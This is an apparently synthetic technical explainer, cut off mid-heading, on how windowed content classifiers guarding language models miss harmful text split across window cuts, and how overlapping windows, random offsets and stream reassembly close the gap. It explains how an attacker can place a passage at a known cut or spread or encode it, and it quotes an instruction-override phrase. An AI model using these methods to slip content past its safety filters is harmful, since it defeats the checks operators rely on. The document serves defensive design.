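# Chunk-boundary evasion of content classifiers and the use of overlapping windows

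## How a classifier with a fixed window reads a long text

A content classifier is a program that scores how likely a text is to belong to an unwanted category, such as instructions for making a weapon. Companies that offer large language models run classifiers on the model's input, its output, or both, and block any text that scores too high. The classifier is usually far smaller than the model it protects. Many classifiers can read only a few hundred tokens (usually words or parts of words) at a time. A longer text therefore has to be split into pieces, called windows, and the classifier scores each window separately.

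When a harmful passage is split between two windows, the classifier processes each part separately and may flag neither, while the language model behind it (the downstream model) receives the whole passage. This failure is called a boundary miss, and "chunk-boundary evasion" means causing one on purpose. The usual remedy is to make neighbouring windows overlap.

### What the classifier is there to catch

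Much of the work on these classifiers concerns prompt injection, which is text planted in a model's input to replace the model's existing instructions. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page with a soup recipe, and a stranger has left a comment on the page telling any AI that reads it to write a poem about teapots instead. The assistant receives the request and the page as one run of text, and it may well write the poem. The documentation page for Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, an open classifier for such text, gives a shorter example: "Ignore your previous instructions."

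Agents are language models that can use tools such as email or a bank account on a user's behalf. They carry more risk than models that only write text, because their tools return text written by strangers. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) describes the common defence, in which a small classifier screens everything a tool returns before the agent receives it. If the classifier flags something, the software drops that text or stops the task and asks a human. Liu calls this the easiest defence to deploy, since it requires no changes to the agent or the model.

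A large language model could instead screen a long text in one pass, but it costs more than a small classifier, and in one comparison it also raised more false alarms. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to find injections in web pages. It wrongly flagged between 1.35% and 7.40% of harmless pages, depending on the page format. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the general models they prompted to do the same job, wrongly flagged about 14% to 15%. The small classifier had trained on pages from the same collection as the test pages, so its advantage would probably be smaller on other pages.

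### Why the window is short

The window length, W, is 512 tokens for ten of the fifteen prompt-injection classifiers that Liu tested, 1,024 for one, and 2,048 for four.

The figure of 512 comes from *BERT* (2018), which introduced a language model whose design many small classifiers still use. *BERT* trained the model on sequences of at most 512 tokens. Longer sequences take disproportionately more computation because of attention, the step in which the model compares every token with every other, so doubling the tokens quadruples the comparisons. To save time, *BERT* used sequences of only 128 tokens for 90% of the training steps, then sequences of 512 for the rest so that the model could learn the later positions.

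Cutting a long text into chunks reduces the number of comparisons the classifier makes. One pass over 5,120 tokens takes about 26 million comparisons in each round of attention, while ten passes over 512 tokens take about 2.6 million in total.

BERT-type models reserve two of the 512 positions for special tokens that mark the start and end of the input. This leaves 510 for text, the limit given in *NLP-based classification of software tools for metagenomics sequencing data analysis* (2022). A template leaves less room. One classifier in Liu's set wraps the text in a chat format, and its documented settings cut the whole prompt at 512 tokens, so a long text pushed the end of the template out of the window. Liu avoided this by shortening the text rather than cutting the whole prompt.

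Downstream models accept much longer inputs than these classifiers do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a maximum input of 922,000 tokens, which a classifier with a 512-token window would need 1,801 non-overlapping windows to cover. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a 512-token window holds a little over one page. The newer classifiers, with 2,048-token windows, hold about five pages and make fewer cuts, but they still make hundreds in the longest inputs.

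### Truncate, cut or slide

The simplest way to handle a text that is too long is to truncate it, keeping the first W tokens and discarding the rest. Hugging Face's *Padding and truncation*, a guide to a popular software library, says that truncating to the longest input a model accepts works "pretty well" in most cases. That may be true when the beginning of a document reveals its topic. *Table Search Using a Deep Contextualized Language Model* (2020) warned that the discarded part could hold important information, and this objection is much stronger for a security filter, because whoever plants the harmful passage may also choose where it goes. Truncation is still common. Liu ran all fifteen classifiers as their documentation prescribes, and eleven received only the beginning of a long input.

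A second method cuts the text into separate windows. The first covers tokens 0 to 511, the next 512 to 1,023, and so on, so the classifier reads every token exactly once. The three versions of Meta's Prompt Guard in Liu's set work this way. *Chunking Strategies for Multimodal AI Systems* (Shashanka, Charan and Banu, 2025) points out the weakness of this method in document search, which also cuts texts into chunks. The search may fail to find an idea that is split between two neighbouring chunks.

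The third treatment is to slide a window along the text. The distance from the start of one window to the start of the next is the stride, S, and when S is smaller than W, neighbouring windows overlap by O = W − S tokens. Sheltron, another classifier in Liu's set, has a window of 1,024 tokens and a stride of 768, so neighbouring windows share 256 tokens. Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, built a detector whose windows are 15 words long and move 5 words at a time, so every word falls into three windows, except near the ends of the document.

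A sliding window can still leave text unread if the software stops too early. In an example with a 1,000-token text, 200-token windows and a stride of 150, Shashanka and colleagues count six windows. The sixth ends at token 950, so the last 50 tokens need a seventh. The formula printed beside the example gives the correct count of seven.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

The classifier gives each window a score, normally between 0 and 1. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* lists example scores of 0.001 for "Hello, world!" and 1.000 for a command to ignore the model's instructions. The operator sets a threshold, often 0.5, and the system flags any window that scores above it.

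The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that the system flags. The true-positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of harmful items that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a TPR means little without the FPR at the same threshold.

A low FPR matters because harmless texts are much more common than injections. If ten of 10,000 tool outputs contain an injection, a classifier with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% catches nine of them and also flags about a hundred harmless outputs, so roughly one alarm in twelve is real. In an agent, each false alarm can stop a task. Liu found that PIGuard, one of the fifteen classifiers, gave the highest possible score to a message confirming that a password had changed.

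The third measure, AUC, needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUC is a useful summary of how well a classifier separates the two groups, but it can be fairly high even when the classifier is useless in practice. On tool outputs from AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks, PIGuard had an AUC of 0.83. At a threshold of 0.5, it caught 73.1% of the injections and flagged 20.0% of the harmless outputs. When Liu raised the threshold until PIGuard flagged only 1% of harmless outputs, it caught 2.1% of the injections.

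This happens because a few harmless items with very high scores barely change the AUC but determine where a strict threshold has to go. Meta's own figures for two generations of Prompt Guard show the same pattern, with the AUC rising only from 0.987 to 0.998 while the TPR at 1% FPR rose from 21.2% to 97.5%. Meta used a private benchmark, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement, but the contrast between the two measures does not depend on whether they can.

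A long text produces many window scores, which the operator must combine into one decision. The usual method is the maximum rule (also known as max-pooling), which gives the document the highest score of any of its windows. Liu applied it to Prompt Guard and Sheltron, and Szczepaniak and colleagues use it too. The reasoning is that one bad paragraph should be enough to flag the document. An average would hide that paragraph. If one window out of twenty scores 0.97 and the others score 0.02, the average is below 0.07. However, under the maximum rule each extra window is another chance of a false alarm, so the false positive rate tends to rise with the length of the text.

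### A passage across the cut

Take a harmful passage of 40 tokens that occupies tokens 490 to 529 of a long text, counting from 0. The software cuts the text every 512 tokens. Tokens 490 to 511, which is 22 of them, end up in the first window, and tokens 512 to 529, the other 18, in the second. (With 510 places for text instead of 512, the split would be 20 and 20.)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the classifier would score a window holding the whole passage 0.97, but scores the first part 0.30 and the second part 0.20. All other windows score close to zero. Under the maximum rule the document scores 0.30, below the threshold of 0.5, so the text goes through. The downstream model then receives all 40 tokens in a row.

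The parts would score much lower than the whole mostly because a passage is often harmful only when its parts are combined. In the soup example, the first window might end with a comment that addresses AI readers and breaks off, and the second might open with a request for a poem about teapots. Each is weak evidence alone, since the comment is unfinished and many innocent pages ask for poems, but together they amount to an attempt to take over the assistant.

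Szczepaniak and colleagues say they use small windows because harmless text around a short payload often dilutes the signal. The complete passage would make up about 8% of a 512-token window, but split between two windows, it makes up about 4% of each.

Training probably adds to the problem. Chen and colleagues trained their text classifier on excerpts cropped around the injection, so half an injection at the edge of a window is likely to be rare in that data. Liu found that classifiers work on inputs whose form resembles their training data. Neither study compared whole passages with split ones, so this effect of training is an inference. A miss is still far from certain, because twenty-two tokens are enough for a complete command, and if the first part contains one, the first window may score high on its own.

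With a stride of 256, the windows start at tokens 0, 256, 512 and so on. The second window covers tokens 256 to 767 and contains the whole passage. The classifier gives that window a score of 0.97, which becomes the document's score under the maximum rule, and the system flags the text.

### Four failures that look alike

A classifier can miss content in long texts in four different ways, and overlapping windows specifically address only one of them.

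| Failure | What the classifier receives | What overlap can do |
|---|---|---|
| Text never read (truncation) | The beginning of the text, without the harmful passage | Nothing by itself; windows have to cover the whole text |
| Text cut (boundary miss) | The whole passage, but in parts that no single window joins | Puts the passage back together, if the overlap is long enough for it |
| Dispersed content | All of the content, with too little in any one window | Little or nothing |
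| Encoded content | The whole passage, in a form the classifier does not recognise | Nothing |

Replacing truncation with overlapping windows often produces a large improvement, but most of the gain comes from covering the whole text, which separate windows also do. A fair test of overlap therefore compares overlapping windows with separate ones.

Dispersed content is harmful content spread so thinly that no single window contains enough of it to score high. Overlap changes where windows begin but not how long they are, so two sentences 2,000 tokens apart will never share a 512-token window, however small the stride. Similarly, a single passage longer than the window length W will never fit in one window. Encoded content, such as text in a cipher, can defeat a classifier even when all of it fits in one window, and the remedy is to decode the text first.

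An operator who has found a miss can tell the four causes apart by making a few changes to the test text. In the example above, starting the passage 22 tokens later puts all of it in the second window, which eliminates a boundary miss. If truncation caused the miss, shifting the passage within the text beyond the limit makes no difference, but moving it to the start of the text does. Dispersed content becomes detectable when the operator gathers the pieces into one window. Encoded content gets through even when it is the entire text and fits into a single window.

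## How much overlap is enough, and what it costs

The stride of 256 in the last example gave an overlap of 256 tokens, which was more than the 40-token passage needed. An overlap of 39 tokens keeps any 40-token passage in one piece, wherever it starts. In general, a passage of length L lies whole in at least one window, at every possible position, if and only if

L ≤ O + 1

where O is the overlap. The rule assumes that the windows cover the text to its end.

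### Where the rule comes from

With tokens numbered from 0, the windows start at 0, S, 2S and so on. Any passage starts some distance r after the start of the last window that begins at or before the passage's first token. This distance ranges from 0 to S − 1, because the next window starts at distance S. The passage fits in this window if r + L ≤ W. If it doesn't fit there, it doesn't fit in any other window, because earlier windows end sooner and later windows start after the passage has begun.

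The worst case is r = S − 1, where the passage starts one token before the next window. The passage then fits only if S − 1 + L ≤ W, which is the same as L ≤ O + 1 because O = W − S. A passage that fits in the worst case also fits at every smaller r, which proves the rule in both directions.

With a window length of W = 512 tokens and a stride of S = 256, the longest passage that always fits in a single window has 257 tokens. If it starts at token 255, it ends at token 511, the last token of the first window. A 258-token passage starting at the same place would run one token past the first window, and the second window, which starts at token 256, would miss the passage's first token. With no overlap, only single tokens are guaranteed to fit in one window.

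Research on image classifiers arrived at the same result. *PatchCleanser* (2021) describes a defence against patches, small areas of an image that an attacker has altered to mislead a classifier. The defence slides a mask across the image so that at least one position hides the whole patch. The paper proves that masks m pixels wide, moved s pixels at a time, can hide any patch up to m − s + 1 pixels wide. The proof is one-dimensional, so it also holds for text, with a window that reads a passage replacing the mask that hides a patch.

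No arrangement of windows can use fewer windows than even spacing and still contain every passage whole. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives a lower limit on the number of masks, and the same kind of counting works for tokens. A window of W tokens can contain whole passages of L tokens that start at W − L + 1 different positions, and a text of N tokens has N − L + 1 possible starting positions. Any arrangement therefore needs at least (N − L + 1)/(W − L + 1) windows, rounded up. For 257-token passages in a 10,000-token text with 512-token windows, the minimum is 39 windows, the same number that even spacing with an overlap of 256 tokens requires.

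The rule ensures only that some window contains the whole passage, so the operator has to combine the results in a way that preserves that window's result. The maximum rule does this, but other methods can lose the benefit of the overlap. *Named Entity Recognition using Sliding Window Approach* (2026) describes software that finds names of people and places in Marathi text. One setting uses windows of 20 tokens with a stride of 15, which keeps any name of up to six tokens whole in at least one window. Where two windows label the same token, the software keeps the label from the later window. If a name occupies tokens 13 to 17, the earlier window contains all of it, while the later window starts at token 15 and contains only the last three tokens. The software still replaces the earlier window's labels for those three tokens with the later window's.

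### The chance of a cut, and who chooses the position

When the overlap is too short for the rule, some positions are still safe. If a passage starts at a random place, every distance r from 0 to S − 1 is about equally likely. The passage fails to fit when r is greater than W − L, which is true of L − 1 − O of the S distances. For a passage no longer than the window, the chance that no window contains all of it is therefore

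max(0, (L − 1 − O)/S).

With 512-token windows and no overlap, the chance that no window contains all of a randomly placed 40-token passage is 39/512, or 7.6%. An overlap of 20 tokens lowers the chance to 19/492, or 3.9%, and an overlap of 39 tokens reduces it to zero. Longer passages are much more likely to be split, with a 58% chance for a 300-token passage when there is no overlap.

An overlap too short to guarantee that one window holds the whole passage still helps a little. When a passage of L tokens is cut, the parts in the two windows add up to L + O tokens, because both windows contain the overlap of O tokens. The larger part has at least half of that total. For a 300-token passage and a 64-token overlap, one window always contains at least 182 tokens of the passage, compared with 150 when there is no overlap.

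Khan and Kevin (2026), in *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?*, measured how accurately a model answers questions about a short passage when only part of it lies inside the window. They tested Laya, a small model that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. A version they had trained on long documents was 28% accurate when the window contained none of the passage, 48% when it contained two fifths, 59% at three fifths and 76% when it contained all of it. Their questions concerned matters such as the mood or urgency of a message, and a harmful passage may lose its meaning faster or slower when it is cut. But the gradual rise in accuracy suggests that the formula overstates the share of misses.

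A 7.6% chance of a cut may be tolerable for texts by people who have never thought about the classifier. But that figure is an average over all positions, and it doesn't apply when someone chooses the position. Without overlap, 39 of every 512 starting positions produce a cut. The window length and stride of an open classifier are public, so a person who controls the surrounding text can choose one of those positions and make a cut certain. Someone without this knowledge can try repeatedly, and 30 attempts at random positions have a 91% chance of producing at least one cut. For this reason, Lyu and colleagues fix only the size of the patch and assume that the attacker may put it anywhere.

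The overlap size is harder to set for text than for images, because the person who writes a harmful passage also decides how long it is. The operator has to pick a maximum passage length and accept that the guarantee doesn't cover longer passages. A sensible way to pick it is to tokenise a sample of known harmful passages with the classifier's own tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and look at the upper percentiles of their token counts. This adapts Khan and Kevin's advice on choosing a window length, which uses a sample of real texts.

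When the target lengths vary, coverage improves gradually as the window or overlap grows. *NitiBench* (2025), a study of question answering on Thai law, cut legal texts into chunks and measured the share of sections that no chunk fully covered. That share fell from 48.7% to 35.6% as the chunk size rose from 212 to 300, and more overlap also reduced it.

### What the overlap costs

A text of N tokens that is longer than one window needs ⌈(N − W)/S⌉ + 1 windows. The table gives the window counts for a 10,000-token text and a classifier that reads 512 tokens of content at a time.

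| Overlap O | Stride S | Windows | Cost relative to no overlap | Longest passage that always fits | Chance that no window contains all of a 300-token passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 512 | 20 | 1.00 | 1 token | 58.4% |
| 64 | 448 | 23 | 1.15 | 65 tokens | 52.5% |
| 256 | 256 | 39 | 1.95 | 257 tokens | 16.8% |
| 384 | 128 | 76 | 3.80 | 385 tokens | 0% |

The first 64 tokens of overlap add only three windows and ensure that every passage of up to 65 tokens appears whole in at least one window. Raising that passage length from 257 to 385 tokens almost doubles the computation.

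For long texts, the number of tokens the classifier reads is close to W/S times the length of the text, because there is one window for every S tokens and each window contains W tokens. Shashanka and colleagues give the same factor for the extra storage that overlapping chunks need in document search. To protect passages of length L, the stride can be at most W − L + 1, so the factor is at least W/(W − L + 1). This minimum is about 2 when the passage is half as long as the window and nearly 10 when it is nine tenths as long. To protect passages as long as the window itself, the stride has to be one token, and the 10,000-token text would need 9,489 windows.

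Shashanka and colleagues suggest an overlap of 10% to 25% of the chunk size, with the exact figure found by experiment. With 512-token windows, a 10% overlap ensures that any passage of up to 52 tokens appears whole in at least one window, and a 25% overlap raises that limit to 129 tokens. Their advice is for document search, where a missed passage usually means a poorer answer. An operator filtering for harmful content should first decide the longest passage that must appear whole in one window, then calculate the overlap from that length.

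Extra windows cost money and also cause false alarms, which Szczepaniak and colleagues found to increase with document length at a fixed threshold.

The delay can grow much less than the total work, because the windows don't depend on each other's results and the hardware can process many at once. Forensics Wiki's *Bulk extractor* describes an older program that searches disks for evidence in this way. The program splits the disk into 16 MiB pages and gives one page to each processor core, so a machine with 24 cores runs roughly 24 times faster than one with a single core. On hardware that can process 20 windows at once, a classifier would take one, two, two and four rounds for the four rows of the table. An overlap of 256 would then cause no more delay than an overlap of 64, although it needs 16 more windows.

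Khan and Kevin timed Laya on a graphics processor. One full 512-token input took 87 milliseconds, a batch of eight took 206, and a scan of an 1,800-token text in eleven overlapping windows took 226. The scan therefore processed eleven inputs in less than three times the time of one. Other jobs were using the same processor, so the exact times are unreliable, but the difference is too large to be noise.

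A longer window also reduces the overhead. *PatchCleanser* fixes the number of masks, then calculates the stride and, from that, the mask width. The same calculation for 257-token passages in a 10,000-token text, with a limit of 20 windows, gives a stride of 488 tokens and a window of 744, which is too long for a 512-token classifier. A classifier with a 2,048-token window needs only six windows for the same guarantee. They contain about 12,300 tokens in total, compared with almost 20,000 for the 39 windows a 512-token classifier needs. Attention offsets some of this saving, because each round requires about 25 million token comparisons for the six long windows and about 10 million for the 39 short ones. A long window also dilutes a short passage with more surrounding text.

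### Room for context

A passage can lie whole in a window and still be hard to classify if it sits right at the edge, because the classifier then lacks the text on one side. If the classifier needs c tokens of context on each side, the passage and its context have to fit together, so the rule becomes

L + 2c ≤ O + 1.

To fit a 40-token passage and 30 tokens of context on each side in one window, the overlap must be at least 99 tokens. As the text gets longer, the compute required then approaches 1.24 times that of no overlap, up from 1.08. Passages at the beginning or end of the text lose nothing, because there is no further context to include.

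The evidence for such a margin comes from other kinds of data. Hugging Face's *Making automatic speech recognition work on large files with Wav2Vec2 in Transformers* reports that speech recognition tends to be poor near the cuts when software divides a recording into separate ten-second pieces. The guide recommends overlapping the pieces and discarding the output from their edges, by default one sixth of the piece at each end. (The guide's "stride" is this discarded margin, not the step between windows.) It says that most of the bad output falls within the discarded parts.

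*OlmoEarth v1.3* (2026) measured the margin needed by a model that processes satellite images in windows of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels. Without a margin, the output had a faint seam where windows met. A margin of 48 pixels on every side removed the seam and increased the number of pixels processed by 9.6%. A margin of 112 pixels brought no further improvement. This suggests that the useful margin may be small compared with the window, but both examples concern models that produce an output for each moment or pixel, whereas a content classifier produces one score for a whole window. An operator would have to measure c for their own classifier by moving a passage towards the edge of a window and recording where the score begins to fall.

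Software for searching disks has long had a similar setting. For example, the options that Kali Linux lists for bulk_extractor include one for page size and another for margin size.

### Count the tokens that the classifier reads

W in these formulas is the number of content tokens that fit in the window alongside the special tokens and any template. In Laya, the question and its possible answers share the 512-token window with the text. Khan and Kevin found that this left only 444 to 485 tokens for the text, depending on the question, and that long descriptions of the answers could reduce that number to 319.

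A small error in the assumed window length can remove most of the protection. Suppose an operator sets a stride of 448 tokens and expects an overlap of 64. If the classifier reads only 485 tokens of each window, the real overlap is 37, and the longest protected passage is 38 tokens instead of the expected 65. If it reads only 444, it misses four tokens between each pair of windows. The operator is unlikely to notice the error from the scores. In the released version of Laya, average confidence was 0.57 whether the decisive text lay inside the window or beyond it.

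The rule works in words, characters or tokens, provided that W, S and L use the same unit. The detector of Szczepaniak and colleagues, with windows of 15 words and a stride of 5, keeps any passage of up to 11 words whole. But most classifiers limit input by tokens, and software that splits text by words can exceed that limit. Khan and Kevin counted about 1.3 tokens per English word, so a window of 390 words comes to roughly 507 tokens. A classifier limited to 485 tokens would drop the last 22, which are part of the overlap with the next window.

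A guarantee also can't safely rest on an average such as 1.3 tokens per word. Code, tables and languages other than English use more tokens per word, and whoever plants a passage may also choose the text around it. The simplest solution is to tokenise the whole text with the classifier's own tokeniser, then cut it by tokens. An operator who has to cut by words or characters should convert with the highest ratio the texts can reach.

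### The end of the text

The guarantee fails if the last tokens lie outside every window. Software that uses only full windows at regular steps can leave up to S − 1 tokens unread. In the earlier 1,000-token example (W = 200, S = 150), six windows miss the last 50 tokens. Anyone who can append text to a document can exploit this gap.

In the formula given by Shashanka and colleagues, the seventh window is short, running from token 901 to token 1,000, counting from 1. Their survey also describes padding, which fills a short window with neutral tokens, and clipping, which can drop the leftover text. Padding preserves the guarantee. Dropping the leftover text saves a window in a search index, but in a content filter it leaves the end of the text unchecked.

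A third treatment is to align the last window with the end of the text, so that it covers tokens 801 to 1,000. *PatchCleanser* places its last mask this way, and Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *C-HAT-Bench*, add such a window when they run detectors of AI-written text over long documents. This treatment gives the same guarantee for short passages as the short window and uses the same number of windows. It also gives the last window 100 more tokens of context, making it as long as the others, so the classifier does not have to score an unusually short input.

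### Other ways to avoid a cut

Some systems cut at natural boundaries in the text. *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering* (Moslonka, 2026) distinguishes fixed-length token windows from chunks that never split a sentence. The system in *Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* (2026) fills each chunk to a target of 300 to 500 tokens, then moves the cut back to the nearest paragraph or section boundary.

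Cutting at sentence ends guarantees that every sentence shorter than the window stays whole, but it can still split a two-sentence passage, such as a comment that addresses AI readers in one sentence and asks for a poem about teapots in the next. It also depends on punctuation, which the writer of the text controls. Shashanka and colleagues warn that poorly punctuated text gives unreliable boundaries and that run-on sentences can produce very large chunks. If a sentence is longer than the window, the software still has to cut it. Hugging Face points out that speech recognition has the same problem, because software that cuts only at silences may not find any in a song or a noisy café.

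Sentence boundaries therefore work best together with overlap. The college-application system repeats about 50 tokens from one chunk to the next, which keeps any passage of up to 51 tokens, and most sentences, intact in at least one chunk. The same rule applies when the overlap is measured in sentences. If each chunk repeats the last two sentences of the one before, any three consecutive sentences appear together in some chunk, as long as they fit in the window.

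The software can also shift all the windows by a random offset, so that nobody can know in advance where the cuts will fall. One scan without overlap still cuts a 40-token passage 7.6% of the time, but two scans with independent offsets both cut it only 0.6% of the time (7.6% of 7.6%). Each scan needs an extra window at the beginning to cover the tokens before the shifted windows start.

Two random scans cost about as much as one scan with an overlap of half a window, but the overlapping scan is the better choice for a passage in a random position. Let x = (L − 1)/W. Both random scans fail with probability x², while the overlapping scan fails with probability 2x − 1, or zero if that is negative. Since x² − (2x − 1) = (1 − x)², which is never negative, the overlapping scan is at least as good for every length up to W. It never fails on passages short enough that x is at most 1/2, while random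 scans still can.

Random offsets help with passages too long for the overlap to protect. With W = 512 and an overlap of 256, someone who knows where the windows start can place a 300-token passage so that it is cut in every window. If the software also shifts the overlapping windows by a random amount, the chance of this drops from 100% to 17%. The offset has to be new for each scan, since a person who can test many texts may be able to work out a fixed one. Repeated attempts still weaken the defence, because a 0.6% chance of a cut per attempt becomes about a 16% chance of at least one cut in 30 attempts.

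An operator can also scan the text twice, with windows of different sizes. Without overlap, this doesn't guarantee that either scan will keep a passage whole, because some cuts coincide. Windows of 256 and 512 tokens are a bad pair because every cut between the longer windows is also a cut between the shorter ones. With windows of 384 and 512 tokens, the cuts coincide only once every 1,536 tokens, and both scans cut a randomly placed 40-token passage 2.5% of the time. A single scan with an overlap of half a window takes about as much compute as the two scans, and at least one of its windows always contains the whole passage.

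The better reason to use two sizes is that short windows contain less harmless text around a short passage, while long windows have room for long passages. With windows of 128 tokens and a stride of 64, any passage of up to 65 tokens fits whole in at least one window. With windows of 512 and a stride of 256, the limit is 257 tokens. Running both takes about four times as much compute as a single scan without overlap. The short windows may also flag more harmless text, since *LongPIBench* (2026), a test of prompt-injection defences on long texts, found that smaller segments led to fewer missed injections but many more false alarms.

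### Text that arrives a little at a time

A language model produces its answer token by token, and a filter on that answer often has to act before the text is complete. The software can collect S new tokens, put the last O tokens of the earlier text (the carry-over buffer) in front of them, and send the result to the classifier. This produces the same windows as a scan of the finished text, so the guarantee is the same, and the buffer must hold L − 1 tokens to cover passages of up to L tokens. When the answer ends, the software must also check any remaining new tokens, even if there are fewer than S.

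Hugging Face describes this method for live speech recognition, where the software processes overlapping ten-second pieces as the sound comes in. According to its guide, this takes many more runs of the model than processing a finished file.

The buffer guarantees that the classifier will receive the whole passage in one window, but a reader may see part of the passage first. Suppose the software releases each batch of tokens as soon as the classifier has passed it. A 40-token passage may have its first 22 tokens at the end of one batch and the other 18 in the next. The first check finds nothing, so the reader already has the 22 tokens when the second check flags the passage.

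To hold back the entire passage, the software has to delay the last L − 1 tokens of each checked batch until the next check, because they could be the start of a passage that is still incomplete. With W = 512 and S = 256, withholding full 257-token passages means delaying 256 checked tokens while up to 256 new ones accumulate, so the reader can be up to 512 tokens behind the model. Reducing the stride to 64 cuts the maximum delay to 320 tokens, but the classifier then processes eight times as many tokens as it would without overlap.

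## Split signatures in network intrusion detection

The problem of split passages arose in network security in the 1990s. Computers send data over the internet in packets, small pieces that the receiving machine puts back together. An intrusion detection system (here called a monitor) examines copies of these packets for signs of an attack. Most monitors searched for signatures, strings of bytes known to occur in particular attacks. If a signature was split across two packets, a monitor that searched each packet separately missed it, but the receiving machine still joined the halves and acted on the whole.

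Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, stated the problem more generally. A monitor cannot directly observe how the machine it protects processes packets, so it has to predict this from the packets themselves. It fails when its reconstruction of the traffic differs from the machine's, either by including data the machine discards or by leaving out data the machine accepts. Ptacek and Newsham tested four of the most popular commercial monitors and found all four vulnerable. According to Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, none of the four correctly reassembled fragmented packets.

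### Reassembling the stream

The most direct defence is for the monitor to rebuild the data as the receiving machine does, then search the result. In TCP, the protocol behind most web traffic, each packet has a sequence number that gives the position of its data in the stream. The monitor groups packets by connection and puts their data in order by sequence number. If a packet is missing, the monitor stores the later ones until it arrives. A signature that was split between two packets is then continuous in the rebuilt data.

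Reassembling streams takes memory for every open connection. *Detecting Evasion Attacks at High Speeds without Reassembly* (Varghese, Fingerhut and Bonomi, 2006) estimates that a monitor needs at least 128 bits per connection to record which machines are communicating and which byte comes next, even if every packet arrives in order. Many products advertised support for a million simultaneous connections, which would take at least 128 megabits. Storing data that arrives after a missing packet takes more memory. The monitor also can't quickly discard its record of an inactive connection, because the rest of a signature may arrive much later.

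Ptacek and Newsham warn that an attacker can make a naive monitor run out of memory by starting to send many pieces of data and never finishing them. Deleting old fragments prevents this, but if the monitor deletes fragments that the receiving machine still holds, the two will again reconstruct different data. The monitor works on copies of the traffic, so if it crashes, the traffic keeps flowing and the network is unprotected. Ptacek and Newsham call such a system "fail-open".

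### Carrying the search across the cut

A monitor that receives packets in order can save the state of its search at the end of one packet and resume from there in the next, so it doesn't have to keep the text it has already searched. Aho and Corasick (1975), in *Efficient String Matching*, describe a suitable method, developed for finding keywords in a library's index of titles. Their program reads a text one character at a time and moves between numbered states. Each state represents the longest ending of the text read so far that is also the beginning of a keyword.

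"Efficient String Matching: An Aid to Bibliographic Search" gives an example with the keywords "he", "she", "his" and "hers" and the text "ushers", which contains all of them except "his". If the text arrives in two packets, "ush" and "ers", neither packet contains a keyword.

| Packet | Character | State afterwards | What the state stands for | Keywords found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u | 0 | nothing | |
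| 1 | s | 3 | s | |
| 1 | h | 4 | sh | |
| 2 | e | 5 | she | she, he |
| 2 | r | 8 | her | |
| 2 | s | 9 | hers | hers |

The monitor saves state 4 at the end of the first packet and starts the second packet in that state, so the "e" completes both "she" and "he". No keyword begins with "sher", so at the "r" the monitor falls back to "he", a shorter ending that also begins a keyword, and extends it to "her". If the monitor had returned to state 0 between packets, it would have searched "ers" alone and found nothing.

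With the saved state number, the program finds exactly the same keywords as it would in uncut text. Aho and Corasick show that the state always represents the longest ending of the text read so far that begins a keyword. If a cut splits a keyword, the part before the cut is either that ending or contained in it. Characters before that ending can't affect a later match.

The state takes very little memory. The example has ten states, so four bits can store the current one. In general, the number of states is at most one more than the total number of characters in the keywords, so signatures totaling a million bytes need 20 bits per connection. For a million connections, that adds 20 megabits to the 128 megabits the monitor needs anyway. The search is also fast, since a text of n characters takes fewer than 2n moves between states, however many keywords there are.

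Aho and Corasick's program and overlapping windows both preserve the part of a keyword that comes before a cut. That part is at most L − 1 characters for a keyword of L characters, so windows must overlap by L − 1 characters to keep the keyword whole. Overlapping windows read those characters again, while the program stores a state number in their place and reads each character once.

The monitor still has to hold out-of-order packets in memory until the missing earlier ones arrive, so an attacker can still exhaust its memory. The monitor also loses its saved states when it restarts. Handley and colleagues point out that operators can't avoid occasional restarts, and that a connection kept open long enough will probably span one.

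### Rewriting ambiguous traffic

Even a monitor that reassembles traffic carefully can get the wrong result, because some traffic can be reassembled in more than one way. If two fragments contain different data for the same position, some machines keep the older data and others keep the newer. Ptacek and Newsham found that Windows NT 4.0 always kept the older data, while Linux replaced it in some cases, so a monitor that protects both systems can't apply one rule to all traffic.

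Handley and colleagues propose a normaliser, a device that sits in the path of the traffic and rewrites it so that it can be interpreted in only one way. If two copies of the same data conflict, the normaliser can replace the second with the first. The monitor and the receiving machine then get the same text, whichever copy the machine would otherwise have used. The normaliser also joins fragments before it forwards a packet. Handley and colleagues identified 73 such corrections, and their test program made 54.

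To detect a conflict, the normaliser has to store data that the receiver has not yet acknowledged. Varghese and colleagues estimate that this takes about ten times the minimum memory, or 1,280 megabits for a million connections.

The processing load was acceptable in 2001. On a PC that cost less than $1,000, the test program could check about 101,000 packets of recorded traffic per second, compared with 727,000 when it only copied them. Handley and colleagues also simulated an attack by breaking the packets into small fragments and shuffling them. When they shuffled the fragments over intervals of 2,000 instead of 100, the number of incomplete packets in memory rose from 70 to 335, and the input the program could handle fell from 86 to 41 megabits per second.

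An attacker can also try to fill a normaliser's memory, but because all traffic passes through the normaliser, it can block whatever it has no room to check. Handley and colleagues suggest that when memory runs short, the normaliser should first drop connections that make no progress. But an attacker may cause it to drop legitimate connections, which reduces the network's availability rather than its protection.

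Normalisation can also break harmless uses of the network. For example, raising the number of further steps that a packet may take disables traceroute, which uses low values to map a packet's path. Some ambiguities remain whatever the normaliser does. TCP lets a sender mark a position in the data as urgent. Handley and colleagues explain that if the mark is on the "b" of "robot", the application may receive either "robot" or "root", depending on application settings that the normaliser doesn't have. They think this case is unlikely to matter in practice, but it shows that having every byte isn't always enough for a filter to determine what text the receiver will get. Reliable detection of conflicting copies remained a research problem for years, and Vutukuru, Balakrishnan and Paxson (2008) call it a particularly challenging step in *Efficient and Robust TCP Stream Normalization*.

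### Dividing the signature

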